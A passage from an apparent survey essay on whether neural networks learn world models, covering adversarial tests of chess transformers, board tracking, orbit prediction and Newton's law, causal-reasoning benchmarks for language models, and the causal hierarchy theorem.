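where M(b | s, a) is the probability that the network gives to the reply b. In words, the program tries each of its legal moves and picks the one after which the network finds some illegal reply most probable. Balogh and Jelasity ran each attack from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the network's own training data.

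This attack succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. In ordinary test games, the networks trained on ten million random games had picked legal moves more than 99.8% of the time. The attack's successes include games in which the network wrongly predicted that the game was over, which also breaks the rules but seems a less serious sign of confusion about the board. The attack led to illegal moves in 36–51% of games against the networks trained on ten million random games. The ordinary next-move network in this group also broke the rules in 26% of the games it played against itself, where no opponent was choosing moves to cause errors.

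Training on more data reliably made the networks harder to attack. With ordinary next-move training, the strongest attack took an average of 21 moves to succeed against the network trained on 500,000 random games, and 52 against the one trained on ten million.

The effect of the training objective is less clear. One alternative objective trained the network to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting the move actually played. On ten million random games, this raised the average length of a game under attack from 52 moves to 81. On Lichess games, an opponent playing random moves provoked an error in 91% of games with this objective, compared with 11% with the ordinary one, but the difference may be due to game length. Games with the alternative objective lasted 132 moves on average after the opening, close to the training data's 150-move limit, beyond which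 many networks became very unreliable. The ordinary Lichess network's games averaged only 50 moves, so it had far fewer chances to fail.

Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse after 150 moves as evidence that the networks don't use an abstract board independent of the game's length. Part of the collapse has a simpler explanation. GPT-2, the design they used, learns a separate code for each position in a sequence, so the codes for positions that don't occur in training are never trained. When they repeated the experiments with the LLaMA design, which encodes position differently, some networks continued to play legally past move 150, but the LLaMA networks were otherwise even less sound.

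The ordinary Lichess network looked the most robust, but only near familiar games. Balogh and Jelasity tested this by replacing the openings with random legal moves and running the attacks again.

| Opening | Errors against random play | Errors against the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from training games | 10.7% | About 38.5% |
| 20 random moves | 24.4% | 66.7% |
| 40 random moves | 36.0% | 78.5% |
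| 60 random moves | 49.5% | 86.4% |

The random openings are also longer, which may explain some of the increase. Still, most of the network's apparent soundness seems to have come from its moves leading games to positions like those in its training data.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their 270-million-parameter network consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. Both results can be right, because a network may handle nearly all strange positions and still have weaknesses that a thorough search will find. Which result matters more depends on whether a person or program will search for those weaknesses.

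### Does the decoded board affect the move?

Linear probes recovered the board well from many of these chess networks, so Balogh and Jelasity asked whether the networks used this information. They built a second attack that chose moves to make the decoded board as wrong as possible. It made the probe less accurate, but it was much weaker than the attack on the moves themselves. Against the ordinary network trained on ten million random games, it succeeded 54% of the time rather than 97%. Of the illegal moves it did provoke, only 14% would have been legal on the decoded board.

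Balogh and Jelasity also trained some networks to predict the board and the next move together. With the larger datasets, the decoded boards became almost perfect, but the networks were only slightly sounder. Finally, they calculated which small change to the activations would most improve the decoded board, and which would most improve the predicted move. The directions of these two changes were nearly at right angles in every network, as we would expect if they were unrelated. They conclude that the decoded boards play no causal role in predicting moves in most of the networks.

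That conclusion is probably too broad. Their probes read the last layer, which only converts activations into move probabilities. If earlier layers had used a representation of the board to work out the legal moves, the last layer would no longer need it. The Othello researchers edited earlier layers, and the predicted moves changed to match. The chess results do show that a network can play an illegal move even when its final activations encode the board accurately, which is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as evidence of sound play.

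### Tracking the board under random play

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks on ten million human games from Lichess to output the complete position after every move. Each answer has 75 parts, covering the contents of the 64 squares and details such as whose turn it is, who can still castle, and how many moves have passed. An answer counts as correct only if every part is right. The task tests whether a network can learn to track a world when trained to do so, rather than whether it learns to as a by-product of predicting moves.

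They compared a transformer, which can access every earlier move, with three recurrent designs, which carry forward a fixed-size internal state and update it after each move. They tested the networks on new human games and on games of random legal moves. Random games last much longer (328 moves on average, counting each player's separately, against 69 for human games), so the tests also included a set of random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones. The table gives the share of positions that the largest networks, with 35–43 million parameters, got completely right.

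| Network | Human games | Random games, human lengths | Random games, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The middle column is fairly encouraging. Nearly all these positions look nothing like human chess, yet the networks still get at least 96% of them exactly right. Memorisation can't explain the results on human games either, since accuracy stayed above 99.9% on positions that never occur in the training data. But small error rates add up over a game. In random games as long as human ones, the transformer tracked 77% of games without a mistake, and Mamba-3 tracked 89%.

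Accuracy drops far more when games are long than when they are strange. In full-length random games, the transformer got 80% of positions right around move 170, 38% around move 330, and almost none after move 400. Even then, about 96% of the individual parts of each position were correct, so a typical wrong answer contained only a few errors. Some errors were in the move counters, which reach values rarely seen in human games. Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right in 87% of positions, but both counters right in only 66%.

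On human games, the transformer with around 8 million parameters got 74% of positions right, while recurrent networks of about that size got 97–99%. With more parameters, all four designs became almost perfect on human games but still differed on random play.

### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

A network might track the state of its world accurately but be unable to apply what it has learned to new problems. Kepler could predict the planets' paths by fitting ellipses, but Newton's law of gravity also explained the forces behind those paths and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

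Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalises from a few examples. Any learner has to make assumptions to go beyond its data, and these assumptions are its inductive bias. If a network has learned that an Othello game is really about the board, it should find it natural to learn new facts that depend only on the board. For a world with a finite number of states, the procedure is:

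1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune the network (train it further) on 100 labelled sequences.
3. Record its predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels.
5. Measure how often it gives the same prediction to sequences with the same state, and how often it gives different predictions to sequences with different states.

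Either label could be right for a state missing from the 100 examples, so the test scores the pattern of the predictions rather than their accuracy. It measures what the network relies on when it learns something new, unlike an ordinary probe, which measures what someone can read from the activations.

On Othello, training a transformer to predict moves gave it no advantage over one that started from random weights. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, against 0.71 for the other transformer (1 is perfect), and 0.62 for separating different boards, against 0.84. The networks tended to group together boards with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the board, the predicted board often had the wrong discs but exactly the right set of legal moves. As we saw, Othello-GPT's training signal also mainly rewards grouping boards by their legal moves.

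The second score could penalise a network that has an excellent representation of the board. The random labels for two boards that differ by one disc are unrelated, but a network that encodes the board square by square would naturally give those boards similar predictions. The scores still have some practical value, because networks that did better on them also did better at learning real properties of the board, such as which colour has more discs.

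For the orbits, the team trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and learned to predict the next ones. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999). In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team fine-tuned the transformer on simple functions of this state and found that it often gave similar answers for very different states, and different answers for similar ones.

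They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. By Newton's law this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no network could work it out from the positions. The researchers allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left the network to learn mainly how force changes with distance. It still did badly. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits some numbers, to summarise its predictions on five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple model that had the true state as its input.

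The result shows that excellent orbit predictions did not make the force easy to learn. We shouldn't conclude that the network literally contains the cosine of a cosine, because a search for a short formula has to return one even when none describes the predictions well.

### From Kepler to Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network's design was to blame. They made three changes, using simpler data in which a single planet orbits a fixed sun.

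The first was to replace tokens with continuous coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbours. It had to learn the geometry of space from the data, and it learned it badly. In the released network, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the bins' internal codes with an R² of only about 0.86. Without accurate distances, there is little hope of finding a law that depends on 1/r². In small experiments with waves along a line, Liu and colleagues found that

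1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes roughly 2.2 times as much data to compensate.

With continuous coordinates, small errors built up as the network fed its predictions back in, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. The second change fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to recover from imperfect inputs. The network then predicted more accurately than the binned versions at every amount of data tested.

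Even so, the network's internal representation was closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's explanation of them by force. When the network was given 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the measurements of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. The third change limited the network to the two latest positions. The results then reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

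Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines acceleration. For a short time step Δt,

r_{t+1} ≈ 2r_t − r_{t−1} + a_t Δt²

where r_t is the planet's position at step t and a_t is its acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With only two positions available, fitting an ellipse is no longer an easy way to predict the next one.

The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same equation can be rearranged to give the force as roughly a weighted sum of the two input positions and the next one. A linear probe might therefore find the force in any layer that contains both inputs and a good prediction of the next position, even if the network did not compute the force to make that prediction. Editing the encoded force and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues rely on linear probes, so their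 result does not directly address the fine-tuning failures that Vafa and colleagues reported.

The "Newtonian" network predicted worse than the "Keplerian" one, which saw long histories, because ellipses fitted to many points are less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the Keplerian network. Someone who already knows the form of Newton's law can easily choose a context of two positions, but a scientist studying an unknown process wouldn't know how much history to remove. Liu and colleagues suggest that predicting radically new situations requires learning the underlying mechanism, but they present this as speculation and their experiments don't test it.

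### What small models can tell us about large ones

Small networks in closed worlds are useful to study because we know the rules exactly. The compression test needs a list of true states, and the chess attack needs a way to check moves against the rules, but ordinary language has neither. Vafa and colleagues (2024) applied their tests to language models using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but it scored only 0.21 for treating equivalent sets of clues alike and 0.56 for recall in distinguishing sets that weren't equivalent. These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 is far behind current models.

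The small models provide counterexamples that matter at any scale. They show that accurate predictions, or even a readable encoding of the state, don't guarantee that a network will follow the rules in unfamiliar situations. If anything, it's easier to wrongly assume that a larger model will, because it has fewer visible failures on ordinary data.

The small networks' failure rates don't carry over to large language models. More data made the chess networks sounder, and larger networks were generally better at tracking random games, but we can't predict from either trend how a model thousands of times larger would perform. Large language models are also trained on text that includes the rules of chess and Newton's law, which the small networks had to infer from moves and positions. A large language model can also write down the board after each move, or run a program that keeps track of it.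 A system that does this may play legally for hundreds of moves even if its activations alone wouldn't track the position accurately.

Success in a small world is also limited evidence. Walker and Lyons point out that chess has no noisy observations, chance events or hidden information, and warn against treating a high score on their benchmark as proof of a general ability to model the world. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has to infer its state from incomplete information, and nobody can give it a complete list of legal moves.

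## Can language models answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals?

The Othello and chess networks had to learn the rules of their games from examples. With a language model, we can describe a situation in words and ask what would happen if something in it changed. A correct answer is hard to interpret, because it may have been in the training data, or the model may have learned a shortcut that works only on questions of that type.

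### Remembered answers and calculated ones

Would a thermometer show a lower temperature if someone carried it up a mountain? This question is about an intervention, but many texts give the answer. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) point out that commonsense questions like this one mix causal knowledge with causal reasoning, so a right answer doesn't show which the model used.

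Formal benchmarks try to separate the two by inventing a small causal model and describing it in words. The best known is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. It is a program that generates yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels and computes the right answers from the causal model behind each question. A question in its style might read:

> Struggling in class affects whether a pupil has a tutor and whether the pupil passes. Having a tutor affects whether the pupil passes. Nothing else matters. Among pupils who aren't struggling, 80% pass without a tutor and 90% with one. Among struggling pupils, 30% pass without a tutor and 40% with one. Half of all pupils are struggling, and 80% of them have a tutor, compared with 20% of the others. Does having a tutor make a pupil more likely to pass?

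Simply comparing pupils who have tutors with pupils who don't gives the wrong answer. Only 50% of those with a tutor pass, against 70% of those without, because most pupils with tutors were struggling to begin with. The question is about the effect of giving someone a tutor, which doesn't change who was struggling beforehand:

P(pass | do(tutor)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

P(pass | do(no tutor)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

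So the answer is yes, but it depends on the causal graph as well as the numbers. If tutoring came first and affected whether pupils struggled, perhaps by confusing them, the answer would be no even with the same numbers, because giving everyone a tutor would also make more pupils struggle.

Corr2Cause, another benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests whether models can infer a causal graph from statistics. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but independent of each other, and no other variables are involved. If C affected both A and B, or passed on an influence from one to the other, A and B would normally be correlated. So A and B must both be causes of C. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* found that 17 early models scored close to chance on such problems. Further training helped, but the models failed again when the variable names or the wording changed.

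*Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) reported more success on a task of this kind. A small transformer trained on problems with three or four variables learned to solve problems with five, and was more accurate than GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. The early failures therefore don't show that transformers are incapable of the task.

### The "causal parrots" argument

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that language models recite causal facts without being causal models. They start from a theorem that observational data cannot settle causal questions without further assumptions. Text avoids this limit because it can state causal facts outright. For example, we could work out that altitude affects temperature from measurements in many towns and mountain ranges, or we could read it on Wikipedia. A language model does the equivalent of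 reading it. It also learns false claims this way, which would explain why its causal answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimises its training error. Testing this directly would require tracing the fact in the training data, which they consider infeasible in practice. A more practical test is to ask the model questions whose answers nobody has written down.

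In one experiment, Zečević and colleagues gave models statements about what causes what among the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", then asked whether one of them causes another. GPT-3 answered none of the six questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered all six. (Zečević and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may have seen some of their other test questions, which were already online.) GPT-4 can hardly have remembered facts about Quabs, so it probably applied a general rule about chains of causes. Many texts contain that rule, but applying it to new cases is more than reciting.

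Two papers challenge the claim that text contains only passive observations. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a model can passively read about other people's interventions. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, Alice drinks from a bottle, shrinks, and then reasons about what eating a cake might do. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) adds that scientific writing is full of statements about what happens when someone changes something. The patterns in such writing follow real causal structure because the writers understood it.

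*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) still argues that training on a fixed body of text captures only correlations. That claim is too strong, because such text describes many experiments. Its better objection is that very different situations can produce the same words, so text often doesn't determine what state the world was in. For example, a report of an experiment may leave out the conditions that made it work.

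Asking whether a language model is a parrot is probably too crude. Beckmann and Queloz describe networks that seem only to memorise their training examples for a long time, then abruptly begin to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. Memorised text and general mechanisms can coexist in one language model, so we have to ask which the model relies on for each task.

### Changing the rules of a familiar task

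Another way to test whether a model is reciting is to change a rule that the training text nearly always assumes. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, first released in 2023) does this with 11 kinds of task, including addition in unfamiliar number bases. In base 10, 45 + 36 is 81. In base 9, we carry when a column reaches nine, so 5 + 6 gives 2 with 1 to carry, and the answer is 82. A model that has learned the general method of addition should be able to adapt, while one that has memorised common sums will tend to answer 81.

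The models tested, including GPT-4, had some success under the new rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones. This suggests that they relied partly on familiarity, although people also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. The scores are long out of date, and a current model can write out each step or run a short program.

### High scores on CLadder

Clarke and colleagues used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions, on which guessing would score about 50%. The table shows how several generations of OpenAI's models scored, with and without reasoning at length before answering.

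| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

The gap may only appear to have nearly closed, because surface features are enough to answer many of the questions. Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on features such as the length of the question, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase". It scored 87%. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities. In the tutoring example, these are 80% and 90%, which give the right answer without using the graph. In the questions on collider bias (a misleading correlation that comes from selecting cases by a common effect), the answer depends only on whether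 the question includes the word "not".

Removing the graph and the background conditions from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A model could sometimes guess the missing graph, because the questions were about everyday things. But even with all the probabilities removed, which made it impossible to calculate the answers, the models scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 was also very sensitive to wording. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered its accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%.

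Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions online. Four open models that had probably seen few or none of the questions scored 52–64%, and all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

Some of the results fit this explanation poorly. GPT-5.2 scored 15 points higher when it reasoned at length, though a learned shortcut should also help a model that answers at once. On questions that ask for an overall probability, which require some arithmetic, its score rose from 75% to 99%. GPT-5.5 also did equally well on CLadder's original questions when they used nonsense words or contradicted common sense. The newer models can probably do these calculations, but their CLadder scores can't show how often they do.

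The same models did no better than chance on CounterBench, a benchmark of questions about chains of events with made-up names. GPT-5.5 scored 50.3% with reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol 52.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that skill on CLadder doesn't transfer, but these scores are suspiciously low. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much weaker model, scored 68% in the paper that introduced the test, *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025). The model reached about 90% with a prompt that guided it through abduction, action and prediction and had it check its work.

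The question format may be part of the problem. Half the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%, as several did on most question types in Chen and colleagues' tests. In a typical question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, and the model must answer whether Y would occur without X. The question doesn't specify whether anything else could cause Y, and a model limited to one word can't point this out. CounterBench also has surface patterns that help predict the answers, since the random forest scored 79% on it.

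### Working out what was hidden

True counterfactual questions require abduction, which means inferring the noise from what happened. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) that many tests of "counterfactual" reasoning, including the altered-rule tasks, skip this step. Someone adding in base 9, for example, has all the information and only has to apply a new rule.

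Their own test uses short computer programs. One of them takes an input x, picks a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8, and returns:

- x + r if x is above 15 and r is below 5;
- r × x if x is above 15 and r is 5 or more;
- r − x if x is 15 or less.

Suppose the program returned 23 when x was 20. What would it have returned in the same run if x had been 10? Only r = 3 could have produced 23, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. In the interventional version, the question includes the value r = 3, and the model only has to run the program with the new input. In other programs, several values of r may fit the observed output, and the model has to give every possible answer.

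The table shows how often three models got the whole answer right.

| Model | Simple if-else programs | Programs with while loops | Programs with three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.6% | 4.4% | 41.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.6% | 46.9% | 58.8% |
| o4-mini | 76.2% | 74.4% | 42.3% |

Vashishtha and colleagues report that strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on the interventional ones. Reasoning models were almost perfect on the interventional versions of the programs.

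Part of the drop may have little to do with counterfactuals. Working backwards from a program's output is usually harder than running the program forwards, and finding every possible answer is harder than finding one. Vashishtha and colleagues also count trying every value of r as a failure of reasoning, although it is a valid way to do abduction if the model checks them all. Some models made the clearer mistake of abandoning the search for r and assuming a convenient value.

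Training can improve this skill. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on simple if-else programs, either by having it imitate a stronger model's written reasoning or by rewarding correct answers (reinforcement learning). On programs with three hidden numbers, its score rose from 18% to 23% with imitation and to 36% with reinforcement learning. On programs with loops, its score fell from 3% to 2% with imitation and rose to 8% with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also improved its answers to word problems with an unstated quantity, such as a hidden service fee, so some of what it learned wasn't specific to code.

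These models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores 94% on CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, but that test is easier because every effect follows with certainty from its causes.

### Open-ended questions

Real "what if" questions rarely come with equations. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested models on open-ended questions in which a change has long chains of consequences. GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. The scores depend partly on how much of the expected answer a model covers, so a model with a low score may have left out consequences rather than got them wrong.

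Common sense can mislead a model judging the effects of a policy. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) found that models averaged 68% accuracy on obvious results and 69% on counter-intuitive ones, where guessing would be right a third of the time in both cases. This suggests that the models as a group weren't just choosing the intuitive answer, but they differed widely. GPT-4.1 got only 43% of the counter-intuitive cases right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 73.5% and GPT-5.2 scored higher.

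### Unfamiliar games

Games test whether a model can use causal knowledge to act. Results vary a good deal between tests. *CausalGame* (2026) tests language models as agents in games meant to require causal thinking. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.6, while GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 58.4, almost the same as the much smaller GPT-5 mini.

Alaswad and colleagues invented a game called FLUX and described its rules in ordinary language. Language models won about 11% of games, while agents trained by reinforcement learning won 79%. But those agents had practised in a simulator built from the rules and could see the exact state of the game. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the language models understood the rules.

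ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without giving it any rules. The system has to act to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

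This is strong evidence that models can now adapt to new environments, and it is hard to explain as reciting facts from text. How they adapt is still unclear. A model might represent the environment's rules in its activations, write them down as notes, or find a winning sequence of actions by trial and error without learning most of the rules. Training on similar games may also help. Performance also depends heavily on the software around the model, as the 30-point difference between the two setups shows. Some researchers go further and give language agents a separate causal model to consult.

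### Finding a causal model inside the network

Butkus and Kriegeskorte looked for the mechanism directly, in a small transformer that they trained on a made-up language. The language describes 59,049 structural causal models, each with four variables and equations of the form

V_j = w_jj + Σ w_ij V_i + U_j

where the sum is over the earlier variables, U_j is noise, and each weight w is −1, 0 or 1. Each causal model has a four-letter name.

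The network trained on two kinds of text. One gave a causal model's name, up to two interventions and the noisy results. The other gave some observations and interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answer. For 1,000 of the causal models, training included only the first kind. To answer counterfactual questions about these 1,000, the network had to combine what it had learned about them from experiments with a method learned from other causal models.

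It did this almost perfectly, with an average error of 0.016 for the 1,000 causal models, compared with 2.24 for a baseline that always gives the average answer. Memorisation can't explain this, because the network had never seen a counterfactual answer for any of these models.

The researchers then trained linear probes to read the weights from the network's activations. The probes read one weight with almost 100% accuracy in the middle layers and the other nine with 50–77% accuracy at their best layers, compared with 33% for guessing. In the example they present, the researchers edited the activations to change the encoded V₁-to-V₂ weight from 0 to 1, and the network's answers changed to match the equations with the new weight. This is like the Othello edits, except that the researchers changed an encoded mechanism instead of a disc on a board.

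However, they made the edit in the third layer, where the probe read that weight correctly only 40% of the time, so it is unclear how well the probe had located what the network uses.

The experiment shows that a network trained only to predict text can answer counterfactual questions about a causal model without having seen such answers for that model. It doesn't show that large language models use the same mechanism, because this network learned from tidy reports of experiments and millions of worked counterfactuals, all about one simple family of equations.

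## Can a network learn cause and effect from prediction alone?

Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their network on text that described interventions and answered counterfactual questions. Many other networks learn only from records of what happened, such as sales data or video. A network can predict these records as well as possible and still get cause and effect wrong, because different causal models can produce the same data.

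### Different causes, same data

In the coin example, X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it with an error one time in ten (Y = X xor N). In a second model, Y is the fair coin and X is the copy (X = Y xor N). In a third, neither affects the other, and a hidden event determines both so that they match nine times out of ten. In all three models, X and Y are both 0 in 45% of cases, both 1 in 45%, and different in the other 10%, so the models differ only in what they predict under interventions.

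| | X causes Y | Y causes X | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that X and Y match | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of Y = 1 under do(X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of X = 1 under do(Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The lowest error a network can reach on these pairs is the same whichever model is true, so its accuracy can't show which row of answers about interventions is right. More data would only make estimates of the same frequencies more precise.

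Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is almost universal. Their causal hierarchy theorem is, roughly, that knowing everything at one of Pearl's three levels almost never settles every question at a higher level. More precisely, the interventional level of a structural causal model M\* *collapses* to the observational level if every structural causal model with the same observational distribution as M\* also agrees with it about every intervention. Collapse from counterfactuals to interventions is defined the same way, one level up. They proved that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution has probability zero of being one of them.

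The word "almost" is needed only for counterfactuals. If X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X, experiments settle every counterfactual question. But observations alone never determine the effects of all interventions, whatever the true model is.

This holds even when two variables look unrelated. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two hidden fair coins, U₁ and U₂. Patients get a treatment only if the coins match. They recover if U₁ = 1, or if they get the treatment when U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1. The records contain no examples of the second case, because patients whose coins differ are never treated. Half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. But giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate to three-quarters.

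Making a network bigger doesn't generally let it learn the effects of interventions from observational data alone. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) built causal models out of neural networks and proved that these models can represent any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables. They also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies. Some setting of the weights gives the right answers about interventions, but observational data can't distinguish it from other settings that fit the data equally well and give wrong answers.

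### Ways round the limit

The theorem does not rule out learning causes from richer data or with added assumptions. The most direct solution is to use data that record interventions. When someone repeatedly sets X to 0, Y will equal 1 in a tenth of cases if X causes Y, and in half of them otherwise.

Data from several domains can also help. Suppose someone bends the coin so that X = 1 with probability 0.8. If X causes Y, only the mechanism that sets X has changed, and Y still copies X with the same error rate. If Y causes X, two mechanisms must have changed, because the probability that Y = 1 has risen from 0.5 to 0.74 and the way X depends on Y is also different. The first explanation is simpler, but preferring it means assuming that changes usually affect few mechanisms.

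If we know that X came before Y, we can rule out that Y caused X, but not that something hidden caused both. In silent driving videos, for instance, drivers brake before the ambulance appears, although the siren explains both.

Finally, we can make assumptions about the form of the equations. *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (2014) shows that we can identify the causal direction from the data in xor models like ours if the noise terms are independent and none of them has probability 0 or 0.5 of being 1. The fair coin is excluded because its probability is 0.5. With the bent coin, the reversed equation X = Y xor N no longer fits, because X differs from Y in about 3% of cases when Y = 1 and 31% when Y = 0, whereas independent noise N would produce the same error rate in both. Researchers can also identify the causal direction from observations alone in linear models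 with independent, non-Gaussian noise.

Observations can refute such an assumption, but they can't confirm one strong enough to determine the effect of every intervention. If they could, observations alone would determine those effects, which is impossible. Similarly, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that even unlimited ideal experiments can't statistically verify an assumption that would let us infer all counterfactuals from experiments. This holds even if we know the time order of the variables.

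### Learning to experiment by watching

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network could learn how to run experiments from records of someone else's experiments.

Each episode used a new causal graph over five variables, A to E. An expert set each variable in turn and observed the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. A transformer learned to imitate the expert's actions from records of these episodes, without acting itself. In every training graph, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although the two could be correlated.

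In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E passed through D, and the network had to choose its own actions. It earned close to the maximum reward. Its actions were closer to the best ones than to those of four simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever action had given E its highest value, or relying on correlations. When Lampinen and colleagues used ten variables and marked five as relevant, the network learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination of five was new to it.

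They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. In their game, the reward depended on one hidden feature of an object (its colour, shape or texture). The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two features. Chinchilla could then find out by experiment that the reward depended on the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

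These results are consistent with the hierarchy theorem. The training data contained interventions, although the network only watched them. From this data it learned a method for investigating new graphs, and it got the facts about each one from its own experiments. Follow-up tests confirmed that it had to intervene at test time rather than only observe.

The conditions were favourable, though, because the graphs were small and had no cycles, and the expert based its choices on results that were also available to the network. Imitating the drivers in the silent videos would be harder, because they react to a siren that is missing from the network's data.

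### Recovering hidden variables from many tasks

A network that learns from images has to find the variables, which we were given in the coin example. Many different sets of variables can describe the same images equally well. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives conditions under which a network will still recover the true variables.

In their theory, each latent variable is −1 or +1, and the observed data are an invertible function of the latent variables. With two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, any task is a function of the form

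a + b z₁ + c z₂ + d z₁z₂

A polynomial's degree is the largest number of variables multiplied together in any of its terms. A network could represent z₁ and z₂ themselves, or z₁ and the product z₁z₂. The second option loses no information when z₁ is always 1 or −1, because multiplying z₁ by z₁z₂ then gives z₂. But it makes some tasks harder and others easier.

| Task | Degree if the network represents z₁ and z₂ | Degree if it represents z₁ and z₁z₂ |
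|---|---|---|
| Output z₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Output z₂ | 1 | 2 |
| Output z₁z₂ | 2 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues assume that the network is biased towards solutions with a low total degree, counting both the steps from data to representation and from representation to answer. Without some such bias, the two representations would be equally good, since both allow perfect answers.

The preference for low degree isn't enough to make a network learn the latent variables from a single task, because solving that task directly from the data never has a higher total degree than working out the latent variables first. With many tasks, the network can work out the latent variables once and reuse them, so the degree this step adds per task shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows.

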